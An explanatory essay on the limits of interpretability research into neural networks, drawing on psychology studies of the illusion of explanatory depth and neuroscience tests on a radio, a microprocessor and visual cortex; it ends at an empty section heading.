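# Can we credibly know how little we understand about a trained neural network's internal reasoning?

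## What would it mean to know how little we understand a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output using a very large amount of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights. Developers choose the network's layout and a rule for training it, but the training process sets the weights, adjusting them example after example until the outputs are good enough. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights and learn largely by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability does this by examining the network's internal parts.

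Researchers can read every weight in a trained neural network, rerun it on the same input, and change any number inside it to see what happens, but they still cannot say how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that developers understand those lines well enough to teach them. After training, they cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by citing its weights and arithmetic. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) draws the same contrast: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

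Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, locate the gap in our understanding using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. The top level is the goal of a computation, the middle level is the algorithm that achieves it, and the bottom level is the operations that carry out the algorithm. In a neural network, the bottom level is mostly matrix multiplication. Researchers know essentially all of these operations but don't know the algorithm they carry out.

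There may be no short algorithm that explains what a trained network does. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, and a network that plays it well may rely on a mass of detail that no summary preserves. They suspect that networks trained on the everyday world are more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any rule (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them). They also accept that someone might one day find a compact description. So when researchers fail to explain part of a network, it may be because they missed a simple explanation or because none exists.

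### The parts that researchers examine

A neuron is a single unit in a network's hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Its activation is a single number computed for each input (in a language model, for each token). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives an idealised example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If raising or lowering that activation also shifts the output towards or away from blue things, researchers can reasonably conclude that the neuron stands for blue.

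Many neurons are harder to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, their single connection represents 25 possible relations.

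For this reason, researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually across many neurons, that they think represents one concept. For example, researchers can strengthen or weaken one such pattern to make a language model refuse more or fewer requests. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that they think carries out one task. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in which detectors for wheels and windows feed into a detector for cars.

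A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three concepts. Concept A could activate only the first neuron (1, 0), concept B only the second (0, 1), and concept C both (1, 1). As long as A and B rarely occur together, the pair of activations shows which concept is present, even though each neuron responds to two concepts.

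To undo this overlap, researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to rewrite the activations of 512 neurons in a small language model in terms of 4,096 features. Given the pair (1, 1), a sparse autoencoder would tend to report the single feature C, because that takes fewer active features than A and B together. The preference for few features is the researcher's assumption. If A and B had actually occurred together, that answer would be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the pair of numbers alone.

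Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. They compare the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model gets that concept's token right and otherwise guesses among three, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two concepts. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Zoom In* introduced superposition through a reading of InceptionV1 that Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, now rejects in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

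Researchers test whether part of a network matters by ablation, which means switching the part off or replacing it and seeing how the output changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. But later parts of a network can partly make up for a missing one, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, so the change in the output reflects both the part itself and the reaction of everything downstream.

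All of these are parts of the computation inside the network. Many language models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, which is easy to mistake for that computation. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. Those lines are output, and the internal computation that produced them may or may not have followed the method they describe. Models can also solve some problems without writing any steps. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Experiments are needed to determine whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the network performs.

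### Three senses of "understand"

A researcher who claims to understand part of a network may mean that they can describe what its components do, predict how the network will respond to new inputs, or change something inside it and get the result they expected. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes all three in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must name internal variables and causal pathways, predict new examples and survive tests by intervention. That is a sensible ideal, but according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

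It matters which sense of understanding researchers have in mind, because success in one does not bring success in the others. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers can often read information out of a model's activations even though the model doesn't use it. An accurate description of what a part contains may therefore explain nothing about the output. According to Barez and colleagues, even finding a mechanism that passes causal tests does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

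Researchers can also control a model's output without correctly describing what happens inside it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives the case of a pattern of activations that steers a model's output without representing the concept researchers think it represents. The refusal pattern calls for similar caution. It changes how often a model refuses, but that doesn't rule out that the model also represents refusal elsewhere.

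Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may predict its replies fairly well but know nothing about how it works internally. Two models can even give identical answers using quite different computations, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a team correctly describes 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons, correctly predicts 60 of 100 new outputs, and gets the expected result from 30 of 100 interventions. The team could truthfully say that it understands 90%, 60% or 30% of the network, depending on the measure. A listener who hears only "60%" learns almost nothing without knowing which measure the team used.

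After choosing a sense, one must still choose a level of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the maxim that a neural network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone must also choose the metric that defines precision. In the Goodfire ablation, for example, ignoring the weakest 92.2% of activations leaves out nearly all of them by count but very little as measured by loss. That is good enough for a rough account of how the model works, but if someone must guarantee that the model never does a certain rare and harmful thing, the remaining 2.9% could contain the problem.

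Two leading companies have changed the kind of understanding they pursue. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. Lindsey reports a similar move at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed at a full account of the mechanisms. The home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where that team publishes, states that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. That remark is about describing how models work, so it is consistent with real progress at intervening to catch or correct bad behaviour.

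### Three questions, and calibration

Once we fix a sense of "understand", we can separately ask how much researchers understand, how well they estimate that amount, and whether anyone outside the team can check the estimate.

Calibration is how closely someone's estimate of how much they know matches how much they do know. Suppose an examiner tests understanding in the intervention sense by listing 100 changes to the inside of a network and asking researchers to predict what each change will do to the output. Before seeing the results, the researchers also say how many predictions they expect to get right. Ana expects 80 and gets 50. Ben expects 20 and also gets 50. By this test, they understand the network equally well, but Ana overestimates her understanding by 30 points and Ben underestimates his by the same amount. Chloe expects 10 and gets 10, so she understands the network far less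 than either of them, but only her estimate is accurate.

Both errors can do harm. Ana may approve a model for release based on explanations that fail half the time. Ben may discard a monitoring method that would have worked, or tell a regulator that nothing useful can be learned from a model's internals when a good deal can. Ben's lower figure is no safer or more honest than Ana's, because his 20 is as far from the truth as her 80.

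Now suppose that Chloe works for the company that owns the network, that she chose the 100 changes herself, and that the company publishes only her score. Her estimate is still accurate, but an outsider can't tell. She might have picked unusually hard changes, or given a low figure to look modest. If the outsider chooses the changes, and Chloe hands over her predictions before anyone runs them, the same figure of 10 becomes credible. Someone can therefore know how little they understand without being able to show it, because showing it depends on access to the network as well as on skill.

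### Gaps with and without names

Ana may simply have been overconfident, but a careful researcher can make the same error because some gaps in understanding are not visible.

The work on curve detectors in *Zoom In* is a good example of visible gaps. Curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at particular angles. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for that description. Among other things, they generated images to excite the neurons and got curves, they rotated pictures and saw one neuron stop firing as the neuron for the next angle started, and they built a working imitation by setting weights by hand. They also reported that many small weights feed into these neurons for reasons they did not understand, and that they could not fully exclude some rare other stimulus that makes the neurons fire. Because these gaps are specific, another researcher can study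 the small weights or look for the rare stimulus.

Other gaps have no name because nobody has noticed them. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but in rare cases responds to tornadoes. Someone who had seen only the common cases would have labelled it "Colorado", found that the label fitted every example they had, and had no reason to list anything as missing. The same thing happens with whole models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) quotes a 2021 observation by Elhage and colleagues that creators and users of large models routinely discover capabilities, some of them harmful, years after training.

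Gaps that a researcher doesn't know about distort her estimate of how much she understands, even when she counts honestly. Suppose Ana maps a circuit, finds 40 connections, and can explain 30 of them. She reports that she understands 75% of the circuit. If her method missed another 20 connections, she understands only 30 of 60, or 50%. But 75% could also be too low. If the ten connections she couldn't explain play no part in the task, and there are no others, she understands the whole circuit. She can't tell from her map which case she is in, because it looks the same in both.

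## How often do people overestimate their understanding of a model?

Ana believes she understands more than she does. Psychologists have studied this mistake mostly with household objects. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they know how things like zippers work in far more detail than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their method. The experimenters used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach volunteers to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale. The volunteers then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as a can opener, work. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. *The Illusion of Depth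 of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) adds that they rated themselves again after each of these steps, always judging what they had known at the start. The ratings dropped sharply each time, and the volunteers were often shocked by their own ignorance.

Later studies have replicated the effect. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three studies with 607 participants. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 online participants rate their understanding of six devices, try to explain one, and then rate all six again. Their test result implies that ratings of the explained device fell by about 0.3 standard deviations (the average drop divided by the spread of drops across participants), which psychologists usually class as a small effect.

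Oddly, ratings of the five other devices fell too. People tend to give lower ratings the second time regardless of what happens in between, so two further experiments added a control group that only copied out a text. Trying to explain something still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. For example, after trying to explain how a zipper works, they reported knowing less about how snow forms.

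Thinking about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in what people know about snow. These participants may have reasonably concluded that they knew less in general than they had supposed, or failure may just have made them feel more modest. Either way, a lower self-rating shows that someone changed their mind, but only a separate test of their knowledge can show whether the new rating is more accurate. For example, if Ana fails to explain one circuit and lowers her estimated score for the whole network from 80 to 30, when she would actually score 50, she has replaced an overestimate with an underestimate.

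We also can't tell from these experiments how often people overestimate their understanding. The same average drop could occur if nearly everyone were slightly overconfident or if a minority were extremely overconfident.

People have this illusion mainly about mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil found that people judged their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) and film plots much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. A University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, also found no illusion for common procedures, but did find one for familiar film plots. Procedures are probably an exception because people get feedback on them. People who cook pasta find out whether it worked, but few have tried to explain how a zipper works to someone who could correct them.

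People also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works, often without noticing. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help them. Regular chatbot users can make the same mistake.

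Keil suggested other causes, which Ylikoski summarises. People mistake what they can see by looking at an object for knowledge they have in their heads. They learn what a part does (the brakes stop the car) and assume they also understand the levels below it (the brake lines and pads). Because an explanation has no obvious endpoint, they can't easily check whether theirs is complete. All of these errors are easy to make with neural networks. A researcher can look up any weight, and may easily confuse this ability with knowing what the weights do together. The label "curve detector" describes what a neuron does but leaves out most of how it does it. No one knows what a complete explanation of a large network would look like.

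Expertise doesn't reliably help. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with more education judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately, but overestimated their understanding of the subject they had majored in at college. Its explanation is that they failed to notice how much detail they had forgotten. This differs from the zipper case because these people had once known the material. An engineer who worked through a circuit two years ago may likewise overestimate how well they still understand it.

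### People who work with models

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of practitioners, though it concerns much simpler models than today's chatbots. In it, data scientists examined a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used one of two popular tools. One was a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each input variable, so that anyone can plot and inspect the curves. The other, SHAP, scores how much each input variable contributed to an opaque model's prediction.

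The researchers first tampered with the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. They then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the model and answer questions designed to expose six common problems. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six. Only four of the 11 noticed the age problem. One who missed it said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

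These participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. That rating and the 2.5 out of 6 measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily show overconfidence. A person can read a chart correctly and still fail to ask why it has a spike.

A follow-up survey tested whether 197 people with machine learning experience could read the charts. When asked what the score on the charts stood for, 5.6% described it accurately for charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two types. About half got it completely wrong. Yet roughly two thirds rated the model as ready for use, some because the charts looked reasonable.

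Kaur and colleagues also showed falsified charts to about half of the survey participants. They had rearranged the names of the input variables so that the least important appeared to be the most important. Participants who saw these charts were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable as those who saw the real ones, but less confident that the model was reasonable. So they noticed a problem but blamed the model instead of the chart. An auditor who made this error could reject a sound model because of a faulty explanation.

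The survey also contains evidence in favour of self-assessment. People who were more confident in their understanding of the charts tended to do better on four multiple-choice questions about them, with a correlation of 0.49 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But a correlation doesn't measure whether people's confidence is too high or too low overall. If three people expect to score 90, 80 and 70 but score 50, 40 and 30, the correlation is perfect even though each person overestimated their score by 40 points.

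Participants who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less likely to call the explanations or the model reasonable, although the link with confidence was fairly weak (correlations of −0.17 and −0.27). This doesn't contradict *The Curse of Expertise*, which concerns people's confidence in their own ability to explain, because an experienced person can be rightly suspicious of a model and still overrate their own explanation of it.

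Other studies test whether explanations improve people's understanding as much as their confidence in it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which users who had seen explanations felt that they understood a model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. This comes closer to measuring miscalibration than anything in the data scientists' study, because the users' feeling and the test concern the same thing.

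Explanations can also make people overestimate a system. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with models that answer questions about images. In one condition, the images were in greyscale. Users who saw the models' explanations rated all of the models' abilities higher, including colour, even though the answers were wrong. The experimenters had expected the explanations to help users notice that the models had a problem with colour. Without explanations, users typically gave the models' overall competence the low rating it deserved.

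But explanations sometimes do the opposite. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, covers work in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their measured understanding without significantly changing how much they felt they understood. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier work in which measured understanding rose and self-rated understanding fell. Its own study of novices suggests a plausible reason. The explanations made participants aware of gaps in their understanding. They closed some of these gaps but realised they would never get through all the material, and rated themselves accordingly.

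The explanations lowered novices' confidence, which may have corrected an overestimate or led novices who had rated themselves about right to underrate themselves. Finding out which happened would require comparing their expected scores with their actual ones, as the examiner did with Ana and Ben.

The survey's results on measured understanding are also mixed. In one study, it helped to show users which inputs mattered, or how a different input would have changed the result. In another, only one of several kinds of explanation helped, and only for data in tables. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, have done badly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites one experiment in which heatmaps did not help people predict a network's answers and another in which they helped only slightly. How much an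 explanation misleads people about their own understanding seems to depend heavily on the type of explanation and the task, so no single rate of overestimation would be meaningful, even for ordinary users.

### Is the feeling of understanding evidence?

Most people who say they understand something are reporting a feeling that it has clicked. Philosophers disagree about how reliable that feeling is. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that human overconfidence makes it a highly unreliable guide and, on Ylikoski's reading, that we should give up the notion of understanding altogether. Ylikoski objects that Trout cites no studies of explanation and relies on the claim that people are overconfident in general, which other researchers have disputed. Keil's experiments avoid that dispute because they compare how accurately people judge their own knowledge of mechanisms, facts and procedures, and find large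 errors mainly for mechanisms.

Ylikoski's solution is to separate understanding from the feeling of understanding. He argues that understanding a system is the ability to say what would happen if part of it were different, which people can show by controlling the system, predicting it, or answering questions about it. These are close to the three senses of "understand" that apply to neural networks. People use the feeling to judge when they know enough to stop looking. This is useful in daily life, because nobody has time to learn everything about their car, but people can feel that they understand when they don't, or understand without having the feeling.

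On this view, the feeling of understanding is weak evidence that an explanation is right. For example, a researcher might be right half the time, and feel that she understands in 90% of the cases where she is right and 70% of the cases where she is wrong. Out of 200 explanations, she would have the feeling about 90 correct ones and 70 incorrect ones, so having it raises the chance that she is right from 50% to about 56%. The correlation that Kaur and colleagues found suggests that the feeling does carry some information, so Trout's proposal to discard it goes too far. But a developer who offers it as the main reason to trust an explanation has given very little evidence that the explanation is right.

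Ylikoski gives several reasons to doubt that scientists judge their own understanding better than people explaining zippers do. Keil's volunteers could at least compare their answer with an expert's, while a scientist at the edge of a field has no expert answer to compare with. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialities, and can't judge what those colleagues understand from their own feeling of understanding. Those colleagues also have reasons to sound more certain than they are, since people like to impress others.

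He also describes how people confuse understanding a tool with understanding what they use it on. Someone who masters a difficult mathematical method can mistake the satisfaction of learning it for insight into the phenomenon. Sparse autoencoders are a likely example. Someone may know how to train one, and why it prefers few active features, and still be wrong about what the features it finds do in the language model.

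Ylikoski presents these as hypotheses, says he found little research testing them, and allows that some of them could make scientists underestimate their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) goes further, arguing that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that models which predict well make this worse. In one of its examples, Isaac Newton was asked which of three dice outcomes was most likely. He calculated the answer correctly, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who checked only his answer would have overestimated his understanding.

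Their discussion of aircraft wings is closer to the situation with neural networks. Some specialists say nobody can fully explain how wings work, and others reply that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, already do. Shiffrin and colleagues side with the sceptics, arguing that having the equations is hardly proof of deep understanding and that manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels. Developers who have every weight of a network are in much the same position.

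People also easily misread things much simpler than a neural network. In Canadian data from the 1970s, French-speaking families had fewer children on average than English-speaking ones (1.85 against 1.95), even though they had more both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). This happened because 85% of French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where both groups had smaller families. Most people who saw only the regional figures would conclude that French-speaking families were larger overall. The same reversal can happen when researchers average the effect of an ablation over many kinds of input. The part they switched off could matter more to model A than to model B on every kind of input, and still matter less on average, if the two averages mix the inputs in different proportions.

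How common the illusion is among scientists depends partly on what counts as an illusion. Shiffrin and colleagues stress that every explanation is incomplete. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees but asks whether it follows that scientists generally have illusions. He argues that scientists who see their job as trying to refute explanations will treat all of them as provisional. This seems right as far as it goes. Chloe understood only 10% of what the examiner asked, but she had no illusion about it. An incomplete explanation becomes an illusion only when someone thinks it is more complete than it is. The examples of Newton and the wings don't show how often scientists do that.

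Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data. Similarly, Ylikoski wants scientists to spell out exactly what they are explaining and what they are taking for granted, so that others can find the gaps. Both proposals make the feeling of understanding matter less, which may be easier than making it more accurate. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, points out that science works even though individual scientists' understanding may not be much less patchy than laypeople's.

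### Researchers who take networks apart

None of the experiments above tested people who reverse-engineer large language models. The data scientists in the 2020 study examined models built from decision trees and curves, using tools they hadn't built, and most were seeing the data for the first time. An interpretability researcher may spend months on one network and often builds her own tools, so applying a percentage from the data scientists to interpretability researchers would be a guess.

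Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a neural network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. They give the example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. Researchers often study a neuron by generating the image that activates it most, but for this neuron the method may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. A researcher who saw only the square would form a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

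They also point out that intuitions from everyday space fail for objects with many dimensions. A number picked at random from a standard bell curve will probably be close to zero. But if 10,000 such numbers are used as the coordinates of a point, nearly all the points made this way lie in a thin shell about 100 units from the centre. This is because the square of each number averages 1, so the squares add up to about 10,000, and the distance from the centre is the square root of that sum. The activations in a large model are also lists of thousands of numbers, and researchers often study them by looking at flat plots. *The Flatland Fallacy* makes a similar complaint about psychology, where simple explanations make researchers feel they have understood something complex.

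Interpretability researchers, though, can check their explanations more easily than almost anyone in these studies. Someone who explains a zipper badly may never find out, but a researcher who thinks that a neuron represents blue can change its activation and test the idea within minutes. Quick feedback of this kind seems to help people judge how well they know how to cook pasta, and it might make researchers well calibrated about the claims they test often. It would help them less in estimating how much of the network they have yet to examine, because no single experiment measures that.

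## What does neuroscience show about recognising the limits of one's understanding?

Neuroscientists, too, have no experiment that measures how much of a brain they don't understand. But some have tested their methods on objects that engineers understand completely. If a method can't explain such an object, its results on a brain deserve less confidence.

The idea began as a joke in Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), which imagines biologists using their usual methods to find out why an old transistor radio doesn't work. They buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone finds that the music stops without a long metal rod and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds radios that play without the rod but need a piece of graphite, called the Really Important Component. The two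 camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which component a radio needs.

The biologists end up with a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. With that they can replace a burnt-out part, but they probably can't repair a radio whose adjustable parts are out of tune, because the fault doesn't show in how the parts look or connect. An engineer could repair it, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Engineers' circuit diagrams follow fixed rules and give quantities, so anyone trained can calculate from them, whereas biologists' diagrams mostly show that things affect each other. He also passed on a colleague's observation that fields of biology go through a stage when clear models seem to explain everything, and then a stage when those models fail. If this one scientist's recollection is right, researchers may feel most certain shortly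 before they find out how much they missed.

### Taking apart a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a version of this test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record or disable any transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, which they treated as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

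Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores). The circuit that adds is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

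Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, much as interpretability researchers do with parts of a network in an ablation. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others, so a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, the transistors carry out simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game, and the result would probably not carry over to a fourth game. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from this method if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, at every step. Neuroscientists can rarely arrange that, because even simple behaviour uses many parts of the brain at once.

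Next Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared its rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors had much higher rates at certain levels of brightness, as neurons in visual areas often do. The five they illustrate have no direct role in setting brightness. Their activity and the screen's brightness probably both varied with the stage of the game.

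Other results from the chip looked even more like those from a brain. Pairs of transistors were barely correlated, which suggests that they act independently, yet a model that assumed independence was bad at predicting activity across 64 transistors. Neuroscientists see the same combination in neurons and often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in each region of the chip, they found rhythms that differed between regions. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation, though some neuroscientists treat similar rhythms in the brain as clues to how its regions communicate.

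Granger causality produced both right and wrong results, and researchers could tell them apart only because they had the circuit diagram. The method tests whether the past activity of region A improves predictions of region B beyond what B's own past allows. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator (the store that holds results of arithmetic). But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, which certainly exists, and for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

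Finally, they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns and compared these with 25 signals that engineers had already named. Some of the patterns followed the clock signal that times the chip's operations, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but someone who has found the clock is still far from knowing how the chip adds two numbers.

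Most of what Jonas and Kording found was true, but it didn't explain how the chip works. They could see this only because they had the textbook explanation for comparison. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain has no such explanation, and could easily take tuning and rhythms as signs of progress towards one. Since a chip produces them too, they are poor evidence that anyone has understood the system.

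Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, because brains evolved and their neurons have far more inputs than transistors do. They also applied fairly basic versions of the methods to three start-up sequences, and better methods or better-chosen tasks might have revealed more. Their experiment shows that a set of respected methods can all miss the most important facts about how a system works, with no sign that anything is missing, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real brains.

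### A complete map of a worm

The most common form of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The map doesn't explain how the worm moves, feeds or learns. Jonas and Kording point out that such maps leave out what each neuron does with its inputs, including which chemicals carry its signals and how strongly each connection responds. A line between two neurons may not even show whether the first excites or inhibits the second.

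Biologists can add some of this by experiment. For example, destroying a single neuron can markedly change the worm's behaviour. But as with the Donkey Kong transistor, biologists can know that a behaviour needs a part without knowing what the part does.

The chip shows what would happen if biologists filled in all the missing facts. It is closer in scale and specialisation to the worm than to a mouse, and its transistors behave in a simple and fully known way, so the map was enough to simulate it perfectly. Jonas and Kording still couldn't explain the chip from the map. They tried an algorithm that sorts transistors into types by their connections. It found some sensible groups, such as transistors that store a value, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor. Similarly, a complete enough map of the worm might let biologists simulate it perfectly, but they would still have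 to work out how the simulation works. The developers of a neural network start from this position, because the weights already give the strength and sign of every connection.

### Putting a number on ignorance

Scientists seldom say what percentage of their subject they don't understand. Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated this in 2005 for the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. To estimate how much was understood, they multiplied the share of V1's neurons that researchers had properly studied by the share of those neurons' activity that existing models could predict.

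The slides by Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, set out the numbers. Researchers usually find neurons by lowering a fine electrode into the cortex and listening for impulses. Olshausen estimated that they miss 5–10% of neurons because the impulses are too small, 5–10% because the neurons don't respond to the test images, and 50–60% because the neurons rarely fire. Together these come to between 60% and 80%, or somewhat less if the groups overlap. He settled on what he called a generous estimate, that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the neurons. For those neurons, models predicted 30–40% of the variance (the ups and downs in a neuron's response) when an animal saw natural scenes. The multiplication is then:

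0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

On this estimate, researchers could account for 12–16% of what V1 does and not for the other 84–88%, which Olshausen rounds to 85%.

The calculation counts unstudied neurons as not understood. If the quiet neurons turned out to follow the same models as the others, researchers would account for 30–40% of V1, having learned only that their models applied more widely. Olshausen suspects that quiet neurons may behave differently, in which case his lower figure is closer to the truth, but researchers had not recorded enough of them to tell.

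The number of quiet neurons is uncertain. The estimate relies on studies of the brain's energy use, which imply that neurons in the primate cortex fire only about once a second on average, while many published recordings show much higher rates. Estimating the share of neurons missed also requires an assumption about how firing rates vary. The slides use an exponential distribution, in which most neurons are quiet and a few are very active. If electrodes miss every neuron that fires less than 0.8 times a second, they miss 55% of neurons when the average is one impulse a second, but only 18% when it is four, an average the slides also plot.

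The figure for predicted activity has a different weakness. A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, and no model based on the image can predict that noise. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a 2005 review by Carandini, Demb, Olshausen and colleagues, reports that one group's model predicted about 20% of the total variance in V1. The group later measured the noise and found that a related model predicted about 40% of the variance that wasn't noise. Multiplying each figure by Olshausen's 40% of neurons gives the share of V1 that researchers account for, which is 8% using the first figure and 16% using the second.

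These models also left out things researchers already knew. According to Carandini and colleagues, nobody had yet built a model of V1 neurons that included many of the known complications and tested it on complex films. Some of the missing 85% may therefore have been knowledge that nobody had put together, and Carandini and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the field had a satisfactory grasp of V1. Good predictions can also make a model look better than it is. One model captured 81% of the variance in a retinal cell's response to flickering light, but Carandini and colleagues warn that it would quickly do worse if almost anything about the light changed.

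Other defensible assumptions put the share of V1 that researchers couldn't account for between about 60% (if the unstudied neurons are like the studied ones) and 92% (if noise counts as something to explain). The 85% figure is therefore a rough guess. It is still more useful than saying that much remains unknown, because a critic can see which step to dispute. It also separates neurons that nobody has examined from activity that nobody can predict, which need different remedies.

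The Allen Institute's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* describes a later survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual system, in which fewer than 10% behaved the way scientists had thought most of them did. This supports Olshausen's general suspicion that the familiar neurons are not typical. It can't confirm his 85% figure, because the survey measures something different, the share of neurons that fit the standard description, and covers another species and more areas than V1.

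### A dead salmon and 70 teams

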